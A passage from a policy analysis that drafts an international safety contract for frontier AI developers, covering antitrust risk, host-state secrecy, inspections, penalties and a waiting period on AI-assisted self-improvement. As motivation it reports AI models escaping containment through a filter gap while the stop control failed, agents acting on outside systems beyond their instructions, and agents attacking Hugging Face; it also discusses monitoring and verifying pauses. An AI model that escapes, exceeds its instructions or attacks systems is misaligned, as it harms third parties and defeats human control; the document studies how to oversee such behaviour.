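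The EU and China have similar rules. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit how well their diesel cars cleaned exhaust gases. EU law expressly covers agreements that limit technical development, which could include agreements between AI developers, even though safety is a better motive than the carmakers had. China's Anti-Monopoly Law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology, but exempts some agreements in the public interest.

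#### Exemption, guidance or neither

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption, as Godoy reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (2026). The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

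Many independent specialists also oppose an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects anonymous answers from competition experts, most of whom rejected an exemption but wanted guidance from the authorities. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Department of Justice states whether it intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would only partly reassure developers, because customers could still sue. One expert warned that industries have long passed off anticompetitive standards as safety measures.

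Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers may have more room to coordinate than the antitrust debate implies. The Defense Production Act, for instance, lets the US government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. But the government has to start the process, and the current administration has shown no wish to do so.

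#### What this means for a safety contract

Reporting incidents and admitting inspectors should raise few antitrust problems, provided that the agency does not pass one developer's plans to another. A duty to pause is riskier, and having each developer sign a separate contract with the agency may not remove the risk. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight and asked for minimum ticket prices. The distributors did not need to meet to form an agreement. The Supreme Court let the trial judge infer one because each distributor knew that the plan would work only if the others joined.

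A pause clause that takes effect once enough leading developers have signed would look much the same to a court. The clause protects each developer against its rivals, but that protection is also evidence that they agreed to slow down together. It would be safer for the agency to order a pause for one model at a time, based on that model's test results. It would be safer still for governments to impose the pause by law, because companies that obey a statute are not making an agreement with one another.

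### Must states already regulate dangerous AI?

International law may also limit a host state's choices, including the choice not to regulate. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have a duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. It claims only that extinction cannot be ruled out, not that it is likely. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against irreversible harm. The paper treats this as a general principle of international law that now covers any threat to humanity's existence. It combines the principle with the right to life, which obliges governments to protect people from dangers created by private parties as well as from their own officials.

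The right to life is the stronger part of the argument. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, concluded that states must also control companies on their territory whose activities have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on lives abroad. In its 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice similarly accepted that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private emitters. But the court relied on a scientific consensus about climate change, and Druzin and his co-authors acknowledge that there is none about extinction by AI. The argument would be much easier to make about an escaped model that had already attacked a hospital.

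The precautionary principle is less settled. Druzin and colleagues concede that lawyers still debate its exact scope, and the judges in the 2011 seabed opinion saw only a trend towards making it customary law. The civil rights treaty is also hard to use against the two main host states. China has signed it but never ratified it, and the United States has ratified it but denies that its duties extend to people outside American territory.

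Even if a court accepted the whole argument, the duty would fall on the state, not the developer. It would require reasonable care but would not specify measures such as a 72-hour report or a limit on training. Other governments would also struggle to bring a case, because neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The argument is most useful against a government that forbids a developer to warn the people in danger, because such a government would find it hard to maintain that it regulates AI with care in its own way.

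### Washington, Beijing and the incident channel

The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI incidents directly. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they agreed to start AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence".

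*中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, connects the channel to a near-disaster that CNN had reported a week earlier. In the spring, an American military analyst used a chatbot that wrongly identified a Chinese cargo ship as carrying nuclear components to Iran. Special forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst noticed the mistake. The timing suggests a connection, but neither government has linked the two.

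The texts do not define an incident. Huxiu reports that the two sides had not settled who decides whether an event is a serious threat to national security, or whether each government may set its own threshold for notifying the other. The commentary gives Shenzhen as the venue for the November exchange. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* reports that the channel was still under development on 12 November and that the governments also plan to share methods for testing advanced models.

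Developers have no part in the announced arrangement. If a model escaped from an American laboratory, the Chinese government would learn of it only if the developer told the US government and the US government chose to pass the information on. Both governments probably value that choice more than anything else about the channel, and a reporting contract between a developer and an agency would remove it.

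Neither government looks ready to support such a contract. Trump has rejected calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", and the September accord with American companies is entirely voluntary. Xi took a more measured tone at the summit and stressed human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). But Beijing's interest in safety does not mean it would welcome foreigners into Chinese laboratories.

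The Chinese developer Zhipu joined the Seoul commitments, and in December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a domestic set of safety commitments. Most network operators in China must also report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within four hours, under rules in force since November 2025. A Chinese developer might therefore have to report an escape much sooner than a 72-hour contract would require, but only to the Chinese government.

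If an agreement left these companies out, customers could switch to them. By Huxiu's count, seven or eight of the top 20 models on a popular leaderboard in September were Chinese, and on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, developers used Chinese models about three times as much as American ones. But including the Chinese developers would be difficult. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's model. American developers will hesitate to give an agency information that those companies might see.

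### Three ways to deal with the host state

#### The host state signs too

The host state could be a party to the same agreement as the developer and the agency. It would promise to issue export licences, admit inspectors and enforce the developer's duties. If the state blocked a report, the agency would have a claim against it, and the state could not cite its own law as a defence.

Having the host government sign the agreement is the strongest arrangement and the hardest to get. A government that agrees to sign will also ask for exceptions. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, international inspectors visit private chemical plants in the United States, but Congress allowed the president to refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, an exception the convention does not contain. The United States could also change its mind after signing, because American courts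 apply a later statute over an earlier treaty, and a new president may withdraw. The agency would still have a valid complaint under international law, but there may be no court that can hear it.

#### The host state promises not to obstruct

A government that will not take on safety duties might still sign a short letter to the agency. In it, the government would consent to the contract, grant export licences in advance for incident reports, give inspectors visas, and promise not to penalise the developer for carrying out the contract. The licences have to be granted in advance because an application could easily take longer than 72 hours.

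Such a letter works best against formal obstacles. It would do little about procurement, because a government can nearly always find another reason to stop buying from a company. The Pentagon, for example, described Anthropic as a security risk rather than ordering it to abandon its limits, and one court accepted that description. A letter may also last only as long as the administration that signed it, and a secrecy law would still override a promise that Congress had not approved.

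#### The contract suspends duties that the law forbids

The developer and the agency can also agree, without the government's involvement, to suspend a duty while the law forbids the developer to perform it. Commercial contracts often contain such a clause. A developer could sign an agreement with this clause today without risking prosecution for complying with it.

The contract is weak because the host state could suspend it with a single order. The developer might even welcome that. It could ask officials for a secrecy order after an AI escapes and embarrasses it, or move its riskiest work into a classified project. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), the US Supreme Court considered a similar suspicion about a Swiss company that could not produce bank records because Swiss law forbade it. The Court held that the company should not lose its case for that reason alone if it had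 tried in good faith to comply. The result would have been different if the company had "deliberately courted legal impediments".

A safety contract should likewise excuse the developer only if the developer did not seek the prohibition, applied at once for permission to perform, and did whatever remained legal. Because the agency cannot certify what it is no longer allowed to check, it should also be able to suspend the developer's certificate in the meantime, without this counting as a penalty.

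Some secrecy orders forbid companies from revealing that the orders exist. The developer could confirm every week that no legal order was preventing it from reporting, so that a missed confirmation would alert the agency. Some internet companies have used similar notices about secret government demands for data, but courts have not settled whether a government may force a company to keep publishing a notice that has become false.

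Every contract should include a suspension clause, because it is the only one of these arrangements that needs nothing from the government. But the clause fails on its own when the host state most wants secrecy, so the agency should also ask for a non-obstruction letter. If the government refuses to sign, the other states will at least know that before they open their markets to the developer.

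## A draft agreement for frontier AI developers, clause by clause

No government or developer has proposed the illustrative agreement below, and its deadlines and percentages are starting points for negotiation. The agreement has two parts, like the seabed mining system. A few willing states sign a short treaty that creates an agency and closes their markets to developers without its certificate. Each developer that wants the certificate signs a standard contract with the agency, to which it directly owes its safety duties. A developer's host state may join the treaty, but the other states do not have to wait for it.

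### The treaty and the benefit of signing

> **Article 1.** The parties establish the Frontier AI Agency, which can make contracts, hold money and bring claims in its own name. **Article 2.** A developer may sell access to a frontier model in a party's territory only if it holds the Agency's certificate. The Agency issues one to every developer that signs the standard contract and complies with it. **Article 3.** The courts of each party enforce awards under the contract as they would their own final judgments. **Article 4.** Only the parties vote, but developers have a right to be heard. **Article 5.** The treaty takes effect when its parties account for a fifth of the world's economic output.

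Article 2 gives developers their reason to sign, as access to virus samples did for vaccine makers. The European Union and Japan together would roughly meet the threshold in Article 5. A smaller group could start sooner, but a large developer might leave that group's markets.

The main alternative is a voluntary certificate that gives holders an advantage when they bid for government contracts. States could agree on that more easily, but it would mostly attract developers that already meet the standard.

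### Which companies sign

> **Clause 1.** "The Developer" means the signing parent company and every company it controls. Each is liable for the others' breaches. A company that plans to acquire the Developer or one of its frontier models must sign this contract before the acquisition takes effect. Otherwise, the certificate ends on the day the acquisition takes effect.

xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026. If xAI alone had signed a contract like this one, SpaceX could have trained the next model in a different subsidiary. Adding the word "successors" would not have solved the problem, because a buyer that keeps a company as a subsidiary does not take over its promises. Clause 1 therefore relies on the certificate, which the buyer will want to keep.

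The guarantee Altria gave in the Philip Morris agreement is the closest precedent. Drafters could instead list every bound company by name, which would leave less to argue about in court, but the list would go out of date with each reorganisation. A parent like SpaceX may also object to risking its rocket business over a breach by its AI unit. The agency could accept a cap on the parent's liability if the cap is well above the largest penalty in Clause 7.

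### Which models the contract covers

> **Clause 2.** A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 operations to train or that matches the most capable certified model on the Agency's tests. The contract applies from the start of training, even if the Developer never releases the model.

The EU and California both use computation to identify the most capable models. Computation is easy to measure, but Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that better data and algorithms can make a model stronger without more computation. The second test in Clause 2 is meant to catch such models. The clause also covers unreleased models, which the EU's AI Act largely exempts.

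A contract could cover models based on their capabilities alone, for example any model that can copy itself without help. Finke thinks such rules are possible and notes that they would resemble the companies' own safety policies. But nobody has yet defined capability levels in a way that would withstand attempts to get around them.

### What the developer must do

> **Clause 3.1.** The Developer reports a serious incident to the Agency within 72 hours of the first internal alert. An incident is serious if a model escapes its containment, or acts on an outside system in a way its instructions did not allow, even if nobody suffers harm. **Clause 3.2.** The Developer gives the Agency a written risk assessment before it trains a frontier model and again before it first uses the model internally. The Agency or a tester it licenses examines the model before that first use. **Clause 3.3.** For 60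 days after the examination under Clause 3.2, the Developer does not use the model, or any earlier version of it, to improve the capabilities of other frontier models. The Agency may extend this period to 90 days. Clause 9 sets a shorter period until enough rivals have signed.

Most of these duties come from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by the chief executive of a frontier developer (Amodei, 2026). It outlines an American law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and broader measures to pace development. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". The draft turns part of his outline into duties a company could accept by contract.

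The definition of an incident is deliberately broad. In September 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that OpenAI agents had found freely available information from the American financial regulator and posted it elsewhere on the internet. No secret leaked, but Clause 3.1 would have required OpenAI to report this because the agents had exceeded their instructions on systems that OpenAI did not control. The agency might therefore receive many minor reports, which it could let developers send in weekly batches.

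#### How much time a waiting period buys

The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable models, which then do the same. AI models cannot yet build their successors without people. But METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

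Amodei recommends an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes its commitment not to use a new model for research on improving future models during "the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier". Anthropic decides when training has ended, whether the model advances the frontier and which research counts. Under Clause 3.3, the wait starts only after an outside examination, and it also covers earlier versions of the model, which a developer could otherwise use instead.

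Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much time such measures would buy. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the figures are medians of very uncertain projections:

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
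| 14 days' wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The estimates for the longer wait are based on the generous assumptions that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates by the same method that this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

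Häggström, a critic who wants development to stop, considers a 14-day wait almost worthless. He assumes for the sake of argument that self-improvement would take six more generations of models to reach a critical level, so the waits would add at most 84 days. The longer wait would not satisfy him either, but it would be useful even if the total delay is modest, because outsiders would have two months to study a model before it helps to build the next one.

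Lifland also sees promise in capping the computing power that companies use for AI research, which is the main alternative to Clause 3.3. With a cap, no one would have to decide which model is new. Amodei also proposes letting governments block dangerous training and releases. The draft does not give the agency that power, because a host state would probably resist it more than anything in the contract.

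### Inspection, and how to confirm a pause

> **Clause 4.** Inspectors work at the Developer's sites with the same access as senior research staff. They may enter any site, including a rented data centre, within 24 hours. The Developer keeps complete logs for five years. A tribunal may assume that missing logs would have counted against the Developer.

Geneva Call's deeds are the model for advance consent to inspections. Anthropic has already begun working with evaluators inside the company, but it does so voluntarily. The White House accord offers a weaker alternative, in which the company chooses its own auditor.

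OpenAI's pause in autumn 2026 shows what inspectors would have to examine. On 25 September the company announced it had stopped training its latest models, its second halt in three months. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's incident report linked the pause to an escape on 20 September. A research model had found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the internet, and the control for stopping it failed.

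OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, as Condon reports. On 23 October it announced that training had restarted with tighter security and no internet access (Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). OpenAI had decided for itself what to stop and when to start again. If the pause had been a duty under a contract, an inspector would have needed to check six things:

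1. **Where training could happen.** The developer would list every group of computers large enough to train a frontier model. Cloud companies could confirm which ones it rents.
2. **What the computers were doing.** Electricity use might hardly fall during a pause, because the developer can use the same chips to serve customers. Inspectors would need the record of every job and data on the traffic between chips, which is usually heavier in training. Even this can mislead, since some training consists largely of a model generating answers, much as it does for customers.
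3. **Whether the models changed.** Inspectors could take a digital fingerprint of each model's weights at the start and end of the pause. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. This would not reveal a model that the developer had hidden from them.
4. **What the pause left out.** OpenAI's pause covered the training, evaluation and tool use of its most powerful models, but the company still released a new model four days later, according to Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026). That need not have broken the pause, but inspectors would want a written list of permitted activities.
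5. **Whether the stop control works.** OpenAI now has a system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). An inspector should give such an order without warning and time the result.
6. **Why it is safe to resume.** OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Inspectors should read these documents before training restarts.

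The third and fifth checks are quick. The second needs specialists on site for the whole pause, but without it a developer could slow down and claim to have paused.

### Confidentiality

> **Clause 5.** Model weights and technical secrets stay on the Developer's premises. The Agency publishes its findings within six weeks and may leave out details that would help an attacker or a competitor. A tribunal may order the Agency to disclose confidential evidence. No employment contract or confidentiality agreement prevents anyone from contacting the Agency.

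The deadline for publication comes from the Bangladesh Accord. The tribunal's power to order disclosure follows Judge Hunt's view in the case of the Red Cross interpreter. The main alternative would be complete secrecy of the kind the Red Cross committee has. That might make engineers more candid, but it could leave the agency unable to prove some breaches.

### Where disputes go

> **Clause 6.** The Developer offers to arbitrate any dispute under this contract with the Agency, a member state or the Foundation. The offer lasts for the term of the contract and for five years afterwards. The Permanent Court of Arbitration administers the case, Geneva is the legal seat, and Swiss law governs the contract. The parties agree that their relationship is commercial. An emergency arbitrator, whom the parties choose in advance, can order the Developer to stop an activity within 48 hours.

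The unions in the Bangladesh cases had to work with a clause that named no seat, rules or governing law, so this one names all three. The Foundation is a private body set up to pursue breaches. The reference to commerce should help persuade American and Chinese courts that the agreement is commercial, but it does not bind them. The emergency arbitrator is necessary because a full tribunal might take months to form.

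A permanent court under the treaty, like the chamber for seabed disputes, would produce more consistent rulings over time. But states would have to pay for its judges before anyone brought a case. Courts outside the treaty would also have no general duty to enforce its judgments, whereas the New York Convention generally requires courts in most countries to enforce arbitral awards.

### How large the penalty has to be

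> **Clause 7.** If the Developer conceals a breach, a tribunal may order it to pay 3% of its annual revenue and forfeit a deposit worth another 5%. The Agency then suspends the certificate for at least four months. A Developer that reports its own breach within 72 hours pays only the cost of the investigation. Neither the certificate nor any payment limits the claims of people the Developer has harmed.

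A penalty deters a company only if its expected cost is greater than the gain from a breach. If *G* is the gain and *p* is the chance that the company is caught and has to pay, the penalty must exceed *G* ÷ *p*.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to its securities filing, or about $5.7 billion a month. Suppose a developer of this size uses or sells a model a month too early and gains an extra month's revenue. If the chance of detection is 50%, the penalty has to exceed $5.7 billion ÷ 0.5, or about $11.3 billion, to deter this.

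At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in $68 billion a year, so the EU AI Act's top fine for model providers, 3% of annual turnover, would be about $2 billion. The actual fine would be smaller for a fast-growing company, because the Act uses turnover from the previous financial year. A $2 billion fine would be too small even if detection were certain, because the company would still keep $3.7 billion of its gain.

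Clause 7 fills the gap with a deposit and the loss of market access. Suppose that the member states provide 30% of the developer's revenue:

| Part of the penalty | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | 3% of $68 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Deposit | 5% of $68 billion | $3.4 billion |
| Four months without the certificate | 4 × 30% of $5.7 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Total | | $12.2 billion |

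The total is just above the required $11.3 billion, but it depends on four assumptions:

- **The whole month's revenue is a gain.** This is probably too high for an ordinary breach, because the developer also has costs. If only a fifth of the revenue were profit, the gain would be $1.1 billion and a penalty of $2.3 billion would be enough. But an early start on the next model could be worth far more than a month's sales.
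- **The chance of detection is 50%.** Nobody knows the real figure. At 25% the penalty would have to be $22.7 billion, and at 90% only $6.3 billion, so money spent on inspectors can reduce the penalty that the agency needs.
- **The company weighs risks like an accountant.** Managers who fear prison or disgrace need less deterrence, while managers who expect to win a decisive race may ignore the penalty altogether.
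- **Breaches have no other cost.** In practice a developer might also lose customers and staff.

The deposit would sit in a neutral bank and earn interest for the developer. Suspending the certificate is even easier than collecting the deposit, since the member states control their markets and need no help from a foreign court. But a suspension would hurt hospitals and businesses that rely on the developer's models. Governments could let existing customers keep using their current models and block only new models and customers, though the suspension would then have to last longer to cost the developer as much.

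A much larger fine would be the simplest alternative. Under Swiss law, the parties to a contract can agree on a penalty that is owed without proof of loss, but judges must reduce an excessive one. A tribunal might hesitate to award $11 billion for a concealed incident that harmed nobody. The discount for developers that report themselves should also make large penalties rarer.

Without the last sentence of Clause 7, a developer might present its certificate in court as proof that it had been careful enough. The sentence follows Amodei's view that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and supports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

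### What happens when the host state objects

> **Clause 8.** The Developer need not perform a duty while the law of its host state forbids it, provided that the Developer did not seek the prohibition and has applied for permission to perform. The Agency may suspend the certificate in the meantime. Before signing, the Developer asks its host state for a letter promising not to obstruct the contract.

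The excuse comes from ordinary commercial contracts, and the good-faith condition comes from the American case about Swiss bank secrecy. The American government might allow some of the duties and oppose others. Condon reports that President Trump agreed in September to share information about AI dangers with China but told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". A letter covering incident reports therefore seems more likely than one covering the waiting period, and the agency should accept a partial letter.

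Having the host state join the treaty as a full member would be much stronger than Clause 8. The agency should keep that option open by letting a host state replace the clause with binding promises of its own.

### When the longer wait takes effect

> **Clause 9.** Reporting, testing and inspection begin when the Developer signs. The waiting period in Clause 3.3 is 14 days at first. It rises to 60 days once the developers of four of the five most capable models have signed and the member states have confirmed the increase.

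*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers "are rarely more than a few months apart". A 60-day wait could use up most of a lead that small. The first step in Clause 9 requires no more of a signatory than Anthropic has already accepted, and the second depends on the signatory's rivals, much as treaties depend on a minimum number of ratifications.

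If the longer wait applies only once four of the top five developers have signed, any two can block it by refusing. If three signatures are enough, blocking it takes three refusals, but the signatories might face two strong rivals that do not have to wait. Agreement among the leaders would be difficult in either case. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman discussed a coordinated voluntary pause with OpenAI's staff in September but that rivals might be hard to persuade.

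Because the 60-day step depends on rivals signing, it also carries the greatest antitrust risk in the contract. Confirmation by the member states may help in their own courts but perhaps not in American ones, so developers should first ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter. The international agency could sign the rest of the contract in the meantime.

If the authorities object, the agency could order a longer wait for an individual model based on its test results. OpenAI has acted on similar evidence. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company strengthened its safeguards in August because its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and because early signs suggested that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's own framework.

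### How the agreement ends

> **Clause 10.1.** The contract lasts five years, and the parties may extend it by two years. By the end of the fourth year, the Agency proposes conditions for shortening or ending the waiting period. The reporting duty continues until equivalent legislation applies to the Developer. **Clause 10.2.** The Developer may leave the waiting period on four months' notice if a developer that has not signed is about to overtake the signatories. It gives its evidence in the notice, and a tribunal can review that evidence. The Developer may not leave during an investigation. All duties continue for models it began to train before leaving.

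The periods come from Finke, who studied how states might end an agreement that limits the computation used to train AI. He found that arms-control and environmental treaties mostly regulate how a dissatisfied state can leave. None of those he surveyed sets out conditions under which the whole treaty ends because it has achieved its purpose. He then compared several possible conditions for relaxing the limits:

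- **A fixed date** is easy to verify and has good precedents, but the date may arrive before AI is safe. Developers that expect the limits to lapse could also spend the last year preparing for a burst of training.
- **A period without AI incidents** is also easy to verify. However, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident, and a quiet period under restrictions is weak evidence that development without them would be safe.
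- **Progress in safety research and in society's readiness** matches the purpose best, but experts do not agree on how much progress is enough.
- **An exit for extraordinary events** preserves each state's freedom, but does little to show that the danger has passed.

Finke therefore recommends that states begin with the limits and create an organisation that proposes conditions for relaxing them within five years. Clause 10.1 gives the agency the task of proposing these conditions. If the states cannot agree on them, they can extend the agreement by two years or end it.

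The four months' notice is based on how quickly a competitor could catch up. Finke imagines a state outside the agreement that acquires enough chips for a large training run and starts to build a data centre, which has taken about four months at the fastest so far. This reasoning fits companies less well, because a rival developer may already have data centres and could overtake the signatories sooner. A shorter notice period would protect the signatories better, but it would also let a developer leave just as its most dangerous model was ready. The duties that continue for existing models reduce that danger.

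Clause 10.2 lets a tribunal review the evidence because states have often disputed such exits. North Korea cited American hostility when it announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many other members still do not recognise that withdrawal. The bar on leaving during an investigation resembles a rule in the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, under which a state at war cannot leave until the conflict ends.

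The contract could instead omit any early exit. Finke would prefer this option for states if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI. As long as capable developers remain outside, fewer parties would probably sign an agreement with no exit.

### AI agents that refuse to break the contract

> **Clause 11.** The Developer trains the AI agents it uses in frontier research to refuse any task that would breach this contract. The agents record each refusal in a log that inspectors can read. An agent's act counts as the Developer's own.

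This clause adapts a proposal for states. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that governments could deploy AI agents that follow instructions unless doing so would violate a particular treaty. The article leaves private companies' agents for later work, but the idea suits a developer whose agents do much of its research. Suppose that on the tenth day of the waiting period, a manager tells an agent to use a new model to write training code for that model's successor. The agent would compare the task with Clause 3.3, refuse it and record the request. It would also refuse and record a request to delete the logs of an escape.

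The main attraction is that checking compliance would require less intrusive inspection. As *Treaty-Following AI* explains, states are reluctant to accept monitoring because it can reveal sensitive information. Developers have a similar worry about trade secrets. Inspectors could examine the agents once, take fingerprints of the approved versions and then check that the developer is still using those versions.

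But such agents cannot replace inspectors. The developer trains them and could retrain them or give a forbidden task to a person. An agent would also have to judge whether research improves capabilities or safety, which people find hard. The article suggests settling disputed meanings through either the ordinary rules for interpreting treaties or a special body. Under this contract, the agency could issue interpretations for the agents to follow. Most importantly, a model that escapes its containment has already ignored its developer's limits, so nobody should rely on it to report the escape. An older, well-tested model would be a better monitor.

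### Signs that a clause is failing

Every year, the agency should report on the following signs to the member states, so the states can amend the standard contract before a serious breach.

| Subject | Warning sign | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| Market access | A member state lets an uncertified developer sell | Suspend that state's vote |
| Companies | Engineers or chips move to a firm that the parent says it does not control | Widen the definition of control |
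| Models | Models below the computation threshold match certified ones | Lower the threshold |
| Incident reports | The agency hears of incidents from journalists or cloud companies first | Audit the developer's internal alerts |
| Outside testing | Testers receive a model only days before its first use | Set a minimum testing time |
| Waiting period | Projects labelled as safety research suddenly use much more of a new model's time | Have inspectors approve the labels |
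| Inspection | Requests for records wait for approval by the developer's lawyers | Fine each day of delay |
| Confidentiality | Published findings leave out nearly every detail | Let an independent reviewer decide what to omit |
| Disputes | Tribunals spend their first year on whether they can hear the case | Clarify the arbitration clause |
| Penalty | A developer pays and repeats the breach | Increase the deposit and lengthen suspensions |
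| Host state | Developers use the legal excuse in Clause 8 routinely | Limit how long they can keep a certificate while using it |
| Longer wait | Signatures stop one short of the threshold | Offer more to the missing developer or order waits model by model |
| Exit | Developers give notice shortly before large training runs | Lengthen the notice period |
| AI agents | The refusal logs stay empty | Give the agents forbidden tasks as a test |
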